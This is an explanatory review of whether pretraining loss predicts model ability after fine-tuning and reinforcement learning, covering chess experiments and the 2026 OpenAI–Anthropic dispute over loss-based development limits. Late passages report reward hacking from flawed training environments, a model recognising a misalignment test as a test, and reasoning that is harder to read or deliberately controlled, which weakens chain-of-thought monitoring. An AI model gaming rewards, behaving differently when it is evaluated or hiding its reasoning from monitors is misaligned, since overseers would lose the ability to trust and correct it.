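In four of the five cases, a developer who tuned weight decay for the lowest loss would have chosen too small a value. Han and colleagues attribute the benefit of larger values to plasticity, a model's capacity to learn from further training. Larger weight decay reduced overfitting and made the model's internal representations easier for a linear classifier to separate.

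Higher weight decay was an advantage only among models whose losses were still reasonable, and very large values, such as 10, could raise the loss substantially. For the largest model, the weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss also gave the best results after further training, though one model isn't enough to establish that the mismatch disappears with size. As with network design in base models, loss seems useful for ruling out bad settings but unreliable for choosing among good ones.

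### Reinforcement learning on chess puzzles

A model's ability before reinforcement learning affects the attempts it learns from during that training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, because small models can learn to play it and a computer can check every move.

They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on games that people had played online. Each move was written as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81, and the models learned to predict the next token, exactly as with text. The models then went through two further stages:

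1. The team fine-tuned them on 33,000 chess puzzles. Each example listed several possible continuations of the game and then gave the solution, so the models learned to consider moves before choosing one.
2. In reinforcement learning, the models attempted other puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise.

The team ran reinforcement learning on 36 pretrained models, which had 20, 50, 200 or 680 million parameters and had seen different numbers of games. It measured pass@1, the share of new puzzles that a model solves on a single attempt. Over the range studied, pass@1 rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power C spent on reinforcement learning:

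score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − 20)

L is the pretraining loss, f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of reinforcement learning, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, models with lower loss almost always scored higher. The rank correlation was −0.93 after 10¹⁶ operations and −0.99 after 10²⁰. Loss predicted the scores before reinforcement learning less accurately. The next table applies the team's fitted curves to three losses, in nats per token.

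| Pretraining loss | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after 10²⁰ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 10% | 24% |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% |

Reinforcement learning more than doubles the score at each loss, so it widens the score gap between good and bad base models. Small differences in loss matter a lot here because the fitted minimum is 0.41. Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 removes more than half of the loss above that minimum.

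To test the formula, Shen and colleagues left out one model at a time and predicted its scores from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they predicted the loss from the model's size and training data. When they left out all the models with 680 million parameters, the error for those models rose to 4.8 points, which gives some idea of the risk in predicting larger models' scores from those of smaller ones.

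Even in this experiment, loss did not fully predict the gain g, which depended more on the number of pretraining tokens than on model size. If two models have the same loss but one is ten times smaller and was trained on ten times as many tokens, the fitted coefficients imply that the smaller one gains only modestly more, a little under 1 point, from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

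The chess models also showed no sign of the problem Springer's team reported. At every size, models with more pretraining did better after fine-tuning, although some had seen more than 400 tokens per parameter. Chess may differ from language in this respect, or the harm may depend on the kind of fine-tuning.

The team checked the pattern on language with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. It fine-tuned 14 checkpoints on worked solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Lower pretraining loss again went with higher scores after this training. But all the checkpoints came from a single run, in which loss fell as training went on, so we can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of training on more mathematics.

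Loss looks like a much better predictor in these results than in the ones on fine-tuning, and much of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. The chess models all learned the same task from the same kind of games, with the same training settings, and differed only in size and length of training. Loss is also most reliable for base models under these conditions. Zeng's team varied the training task and the data, and Han's team varied a setting that affects how well models adapt. Nobody has yet shown that loss predicts the results of reinforcement learning equally well across models with different pretraining data.

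### Why the same loss can leave different chances of success

Pretraining loss predicted less well how reinforcement learning changed success over repeated attempts. Shen and colleagues also measured pass@16, the share of puzzles that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. For all but the smallest models, pass@16 hardly rose during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, while further pretraining continued to raise it.

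The difference between one attempt and many matters in reinforcement learning. In the method used for the chess models, each model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and training favours an attempt more the further its reward is above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore has to succeed at least occasionally, and its average loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

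Two models can have the same average loss even when they give very different probabilities to the correct answers. In a toy example where each question has one correct answer, model A gives that answer a probability of 10% every time, so its loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on each question. Model B gives the correct answer a probability of 100% on four fifths of the questions and 1 in 100,000 on the rest, so its average loss is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × ln 100,000, which is also 2.30 nats.

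| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per answer | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Solved in one attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Solved at least once in 16 attempts | 81% | 80% |
| Solved at least once in 256 attempts | Over 99.9% | 80% |

On a normal test, model B looks much better. But in reinforcement learning with 16 attempts per question, model A will succeed at least once on most questions in the first round and can build on those successes. Model B will almost never succeed on the difficult fifth of the questions. If training on one question does not help with others, model A can eventually learn to answer every question, while model B will stay at about 80%.

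Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this idea precise. Let p be the probability of an answer y to a question x in the text the model learned from, and q the probability the model gives it. The coverage profile is the share of answers in that text to which the model gives less than about 1/N of their true probability:

Cov(N) = P[p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N]

A low value is good. In the toy example, the correct answer has a true probability of 1, so the ratio is 10 for model A on every question. At N = 100, model A misses no questions and model B misses a fifth of them. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker keeps the best one. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for this to work, assuming the training text contains good answers often enough. They think some form of coverage is probably necessary for reinforcement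 learning too, but say that the minimum conditions are not known.

Loss does place a limit on the coverage profile. If D is the excess loss added up over a whole answer, then

Cov(N) ≤ D / (ln N − 1)

This limit quickly becomes useless as answers get longer. With an excess of 0.01 nats per token, D is 0.5 for a 50-token answer, and about 400 attempts guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of answers. For a 500-token answer, D is 5, and the same guarantee requires about 10²² attempts.

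Actual coverage can be much better than this limit suggests. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is of a rare kind, and a simple model learns the frequencies of answers from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that the examples include none of the rare kind, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, even though it fails to cover only one answer in 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training generally improves coverage faster than the limit implies, which may be why reinforcement learning can work on long solutions.

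They also trained Transformers to find paths through networks of connected points. In one experiment, the excess loss fell steadily throughout training, but coverage began to worsen partway through. Loss and coverage predicted success within N attempts about equally well when N was small, but coverage was the better predictor when N was large. The checkpoint with the lowest loss therefore did worse with many attempts than some earlier checkpoints.

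A developer can't measure coverage directly, because the true probabilities of text are unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest comparing checkpoints with one another instead. For each checkpoint, the developer counts the held-out answers to which another checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability, repeats this against every other checkpoint, and records the highest count. The developer then chooses the checkpoint with the lowest recorded count. This method picked better checkpoints than loss did in the path-finding task, but that task is artificial and the models were small.

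### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In the toy example, reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already gives sometimes. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of real models. If it is, the base model limits what any later training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model's abilities limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models did better once k reached the hundreds. The trained models solved almost no problems that their base models couldn't also solve, and the base models could already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models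 wrote. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. On this account, training makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduces the number of problems it can solve given many attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets out a theoretical reason to expect this, the same lack of rewards that holds back model B.

However, pass@k is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A correct final answer doesn't prove correct reasoning. If a problem has 1,000 equally plausible answers, random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting the right one in 256 attempts. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, so problems that seem unsolvable in such a test are often ones the model can solve, but rarely.

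A decline in pass@k can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The paper attributes the losses to too much training on problems the model could already solve. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't inevitably cause the decline that Yue and colleagues observed, though the base model may still have had some chance of solving the newly solved problems.

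In chess, one can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues used a model with 50 million parameters to test whether further training merely exaggerates existing preferences. If it did, each move's new probability would be proportional to its old probability raised to some power α above 1. The best single value of α was 1.35, but this rule explained only about 17% of the change. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three. It also strengthened wrong moves on hard puzzles, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose.

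Whether making such a move more likely counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. If a model has a 2% chance of making the move on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of making it at least once in 100 attempts, so by the standard of Yue's team the model could already find it. But someone who asks the model only once would have just a 2% chance of seeing the move, so for them it is new.

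New abilities are even harder to tell apart from more reliable old ones when a task combines several skills. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites experiments in which models learned through reinforcement learning to combine skills they had acquired in pretraining, though it remains unclear how far they can learn entirely new ones. If a base model gets each step of a problem right 60% of the time, it solves five-step problems 8% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If training on these problems raises its success rate to 95% per step, its success rate on 20-step problems rises from 0.004% to 36%. The base model would have had less than a 1% chance of solving such a problem in 256 attempts, so this would count as a new ability on a pass@k test, even though the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

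Studies of what changes inside the models also reach different conclusions about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were not noticeably active early in reinforcement learning but were by the end, and presents them as evidence of new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. The two studies looked at different things, so both could be right.

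Some gains may have little to do with knowledge of either kind. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that tests limit the number of tokens a model may write, so a model can score higher just by finishing in time. The paper counts a problem as evidence of new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. This standard is lenient because a model with a 5% chance of success fails eight times in a row 66% of the time. Even so, the paper's subtitle describes the gains as "Finishing, Reliability, Rarely Reach".

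A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the difficulty of the task. Reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on tasks where it already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks just beyond its current ability. The chess results fit this description.

### How far base-model loss limits the final model

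If Yue and colleagues are right, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. That limit would depend on how much probability the base model gives to correct solutions, which average loss doesn't determine, as toy models A and B show. But if models can build long solutions out of steps they already know, reinforcement learning could solve problems that the base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts.

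Shen and colleagues trained their smallest chess models, with 20 million parameters, by reinforcement learning until their scores began to level off. The estimated ceilings for ten such models ranged from 12% to 47%, and a straight line based on pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. Loss may therefore predict a ceiling when the data, the puzzles and the training method stay the same. The team did not have enough computing power to find the ceiling for larger models.

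Other kinds of post-training can exceed such a limit. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger teacher model, can give it ways of reasoning it did not have before. The result then depends partly on the teacher, which the student's pretraining loss does not measure.

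## The loss figures published by OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in 2026

The experiments on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used small models. Outsiders could not easily check whether loss is equally informative about the largest commercial models, because developers treated their models' losses as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. Microsoft then published a figure for one model, and Anthropic published a series of losses for its own models on 4 December. Pachocki also proposed that companies use loss to limit how far they develop AI, but Anthropic disputes that loss is suited to this.

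### OpenAI's losses on its own code

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of its internal code that it holds out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. *GPT 4.5*, notes on remarks by that model's developers, explains that OpenAI uses this code because it isn't public, so a model can't have picked up copies of it elsewhere. The developers joked that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for a company's code). Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data, but he chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most.

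Pachocki's post links levels of loss to abilities. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the first ChatGPT. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it switched to a model at about 0.76, it began to get what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results, one after another. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

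*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the exchange between the two companies, gives exact loss values for some later models. The table converts these values into the typical probability of the right token, e^(−loss), assuming they are in nats per token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Probability of 100 tokens of code, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
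| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1/3,000 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% | 30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% | 3 million |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% | 54 million |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | 1.3 to 9.7 billion |

A drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token only from 40% to 47%. Over 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, that makes the whole text about 3 million times more probable. This factor applies to one exact wording, so it doesn't measure programming ability.

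The average also mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Suppose 70% of the tokens in the code are easy ones, such as closing brackets and repeated names, on which every model has a loss of 0.1 nats. The other 30% must average 2.8 nats for a model at 0.91 and 2.3 nats for a model at 0.76. On those harder tokens, the typical probability of the correct token rises from 6% to 10%, a much larger relative improvement than across all tokens.

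Pachocki says that loss doesn't fully reflect performance on real tasks and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. He adds that companies' losses are hard to compare because they use different test sets and training data, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. As models approach that minimum, he expects loss to fall more slowly and each small reduction to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

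Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how much the models have improved. If it is 0.6, GPT-4 had an excess loss of 0.31 and GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.16, about half as much. If it is 0.3, the excess has fallen only from 0.61 to 0.46. In Arora and Goyal's theory, each halving of the excess doubles the number of skills a model can combine, so that number would have nearly doubled with the higher floor and grown by about a third with the lower.

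### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI's loss curve is nearly flat for a long time and then drops. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

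The flat stretch may be partly due to the tokenizer. As thezvi points out, OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 per GPT-4 token, so a real improvement would have looked like almost none. The change can't explain the later drop unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

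Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and says OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data. A small test set alone would not produce a sudden drop, since every model predicts the same text and its peculiarities affect them all in a similar way. A change in the training data could produce a drop if, for example, the snapshot relies on software libraries that became popular only after GPT-4's training. Newer models would then predict it better without being more able in general.

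Pachocki matched abilities to losses only after seeing both, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, made the same point, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. In hindsight, anyone can match the most striking ability of a period with the loss reached in that period. The mathematical results are also hard to attribute to lower loss alone, because the model that produced them may have differed from its predecessor in post-training too. As thezvi observes, loss and ability could be correlated simply because everything about these models keeps improving.

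The forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a better test because Pachocki published it in advance. The loss of OpenAI's unreleased November model is only 0.032 above that range, so the test may come soon. But Pachocki didn't say which abilities to expect, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm the forecast.

### Microsoft's figure on the same test

Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test set and uses the same tokenizer, so it could measure a loss directly comparable with OpenAI's. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, gives a loss of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and places it in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. That loss is halfway between those of GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and corresponds to a typical probability of 44%.

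Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes a model called MAI-Base-2, which is apparently the same one. It is a routed network with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active at a time. Microsoft trained it for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia processors and was still post-training it in October.

Equal loss on one company's code is limited evidence of equal ability, because the two models may have learned from different training data. Microsoft's finished model could provide a useful test. If it scores about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, that would suggest that equal base loss predicts similar ability even when different companies trained the models. A large gap would show how much ability depends on the rest of the training process.

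Few other companies could repeat the exercise. Suleyman calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte on new, shared test sets.

### Anthropic's losses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and objects only to basing a limit on it.

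Anthropic's figures are much lower than OpenAI's, but this doesn't show which company has better models. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. According to 机器之心, Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 about a year later. Three successive Sonnet models, from June 2024 to February 2025, all had 0.279. Loss then fell to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026 and to 0.225 in November with an unreleased model, the strongest one Anthropic uses internally.

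Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.0023 a month between Claude 1 and the first of the three Sonnet models, and by about 0.0036 a month between April and November 2026. A fault in OpenAI's test set, which is Ord's worry, cannot explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. But Anthropic's acceleration is mild. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in an analysis of 24 November that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, according to 机器之心. Some of that larger change could still come from the way OpenAI measures loss.

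### Loss compared with an index of ability

Kaplan set the losses beside AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one score per model, using item response theory, a method from the design of exams. In its simplest form, each model has an ability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

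A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. Fitting all the abilities and difficulties together puts models that took different tests on one scale, as long as enough other models link the tests. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Because few results link the two sets of data, scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

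The table gives the pairs that 机器之心 reported. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the same values for the four older OpenAI models and rounds the Sonnet scores to 130, 133 and 140.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own test | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
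| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, as one would expect if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model. Yet o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scores 15.5 points higher. The o3 model scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. That gain is comparable to about a year and a half of progress for the whole industry, since Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The effect is smaller among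 the three Sonnet models, which gain 10.5 points at equal loss.

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. It was a larger pretraining run without o3's training in reasoning. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-4.5's reception as disappointing and quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-4.5's loss on OpenAI's code was lower than that of any earlier OpenAI model in the table, but it wasn't a leading model for coding. This makes it harder to infer even coding ability from the loss figure.

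Over wider ranges of loss, models with lower loss do tend to have higher AECI scores. The correlation is −0.95 among the seven Claude models of 2026 in the table, although those models also improved over time in every other respect. Among the four older OpenAI models it is only 0.08, but adding GPT-6.2 Astra changes it to −0.88. With so few models these correlations are rough, but they fit the pattern in controlled experiments, where loss ranked models well only when the differences in loss were large. Even among the recent Claude models, the unreleased one from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower AECI score.

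Small gaps in AECI are uncertain too. Epoch AI's public scores for o1 and o3, 142.7 and 147.1, are close to Anthropic's, but the two indexes seem to diverge for newer models. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) cites a public score of 173 for Fable 5.2, against 179.4 on AECI. The commenter also notes that Anthropic's documentation lists a score of 177.1 for Mythos 5.2, released the same day as Fable 5.2, and suggests that Anthropic may weight the benchmarks differently in different publications. Anthropic also tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the table can't show which company is ahead.

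### Latent ability or one input among several

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods draw them out. A developer builds a good compressor, then uses prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to "elicit the latent capabilities". If he is right, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI had found a better way to use existing abilities, and GPT-4.5 had more ability than o3 but no one had drawn it out yet. His view has some support. OpenAI says GPT-4 could already use step-by-step reasoning productively, which motivated the later training that strengthened it. The chess experiments are also consistent with his view, since loss predicted scores better after reinforcement learning than before.

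This reading is hard to refute, because one can always say that a low score only means later training has not yet brought out the ability. A fair test would give two base models with different losses exactly the same later training, but the published series contain no such pair. If OpenAI had applied o3's later training to GPT-4.5's base model and the result had scored well above 149, that would be strong evidence for latent ability.

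The table is easier to explain if loss is only one of several things that determine a model's abilities, along with later training and the amount of reasoning at the time of use. On OpenAI's figures, loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so thezvi concludes that most of the company's progress between those models must have come from these other sources.

METR's analysis also fits this view better. METR found that ECI had not accelerated nearly as much as the decline in OpenAI's loss, which according to 机器之心 suggests that a given reduction in loss does not correspond to a stable gain in ECI. The table also supports this view. AECI rose by about 3.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, but by about 1.9 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Pachocki expects each reduction to matter more as loss approaches the floor, so if lower loss were driving the scores, the second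 figure should have been higher. However, the later training of these models also differs, so neither figure isolates the effect of loss.

Another explanation is that equal steps in ECI don't represent equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 may not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Equal drops in loss aren't equal gains in ability either. Models' abilities could therefore be accelerating while ECI rises at a constant rate, especially if the benchmarks don't test the new abilities.

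A low loss also doesn't guarantee that a model is pleasant or practical to work with. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's impression, but Astra has the lowest loss of the released OpenAI models in the table.

The evidence better supports the weaker reading, which is that loss is an important input to ability but later training can outweigh a difference in loss as large as the one between GPT-4.5 and o3. The figures don't rule out the stronger reading, because nobody knows how much less a worse base model would have gained from o3's training.

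### Loss as a common limit

The dispute matters because Pachocki wants companies to use loss to decide when to slow down. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the post or in early press coverage that another developer had agreed.

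Pachocki's main concern is that AI may soon find better ways to pretrain AI. Because the mathematical results arrived so suddenly, he thinks a similarly sudden series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. AI would also speed up research on alignment (making systems reliably do what people intend) and on monitoring, but he doubts it would do so fast enough. A limit on loss would apply whether people or AI made the advances.

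Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. It summarizes a wide range of abilities in one number, and unlike benchmark scores, it doesn't reach a maximum. It can give a warning of a new ability before anyone has thought to test for it. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage when a model learns to pursue goals and may become more dangerous.

Loss may also be a better basis for a limit than computing power, which some laws now use. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. 机器之心 points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that threshold to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven so much recent progress that loss now reflects a model's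 ability far better than computing power does. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations. Anthropic has argued since June for a lower threshold of 10^25.

Several researchers outside OpenAI welcomed the idea. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on in many possible schemes. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone, for the same reason as Kaplan. thezvi urged every leading developer to publish its losses, even if they aren't comparable at first, because how loss changes across one company's series is the most useful part. Researchers at Google DeepMind were more reserved and, according to PYMNTS, say that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

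### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan's first objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) explains that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 had the higher capability score. Any limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have had this effect. Elvis Saravia, an AI researcher who welcomed Anthropic's disclosure, also warned that loss misses the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning.

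A limit meant to contain latent ability should stop GPT-4.5 before o3 if GPT-4.5's base model would have surpassed o3 after the same later training. But if later training creates much of a model's ability, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Pachocki's proposal also includes other measurements, so this objection applies in full only to a limit based on loss alone.

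The second objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Under a limit, a developer would benefit from reporting a higher loss, and Kaplan argues that the loss could rise without making the finished model any weaker. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. To get a lower score on a broad capability index, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and auditors would have a better chance of catching a lie. Pachocki's point that loss "has stood the test of time" doesn't resolve this objection, because all of that experience comes from teams trying to make loss as low as possible.

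Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. A mistake in one environment can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic attributes some recent incidents partly to flawed environments.

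As evidence, Anthropic cites an automated test for misaligned behaviour, in which lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The four models went through post-training in the same batch, according to 机器之心. Kaplan suggests that stronger base models generalise better from training meant to make them behave well.

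He calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to identify the test as a test, which may have made it behave better than usual. The comparison is indirect because it covers four models of different sizes after similar training, whereas the objection concerns a small base model given a great deal of reinforcement learning and a large one given less, which end up equally capable. All the scores come from one company's models on its own test.

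As pretraining loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives overseers less to check. Kaplan acknowledges that OpenAI has found this and that it reported less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra. He also acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when told to. But he says the models used as monitors can improve at the same pace. A commenter on Lifland's post doubts this, because Anthropic appears to train its monitors only on labelled examples. Advances in reinforcement learning would then improve the monitored models but not the monitors.

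### What Anthropic proposes instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. 机器之心 lists a capability index such as ECI, applied after all training is complete; internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring; and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how involved people remain. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would also test the strongest unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to accept such evaluators.

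A capability index would deal with the case of GPT-4.5 and o3, but it lacks some of the advantages of loss. Developers can measure it only after reinforcement learning, when they have already built the model they might have wanted to avoid. It also depends on benchmarks, which models eventually saturate, and it can miss an ability that no benchmark covers. Loss and the index fail in different circumstances, which is a reason to track both.

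Kaplan also supports a waiting period before companies use a new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, with exemptions for work on safety, security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the US Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides which work counts as safety research, and that outsiders cannot check the dates. Outsiders would have similar trouble checking a limit based on loss while each company measures its own models on its own private text.

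## Experiments on paid work

Two randomised trials by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, come closer than pretraining loss or a capability index to measuring how much a model helps someone do a job. In both, professionals did paid tasks with the help of models trained with very different amounts of computing power. Merali did not measure the models' losses, so linking loss to useful work takes an extra step.

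### Three hundred translators

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professional translators who worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one paragraph without help, then five more with either one of 13 language models or no model, assigned at random. The paragraphs came from business, academic and literary texts. The translators earned $10 for the set, plus $2 for each translation that received an average grade of at least 6 out of 7 from three experts.

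Translators took 10 minutes on average to translate a paragraph without a model and 6.9 minutes with one. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, they took 12.3% less time, scored 0.25 points higher and earned 16.1% more per minute. The time fell by 21.1% per tenfold increase for the half who had been slower on the unaided paragraph, and by 4.9% for the faster half.

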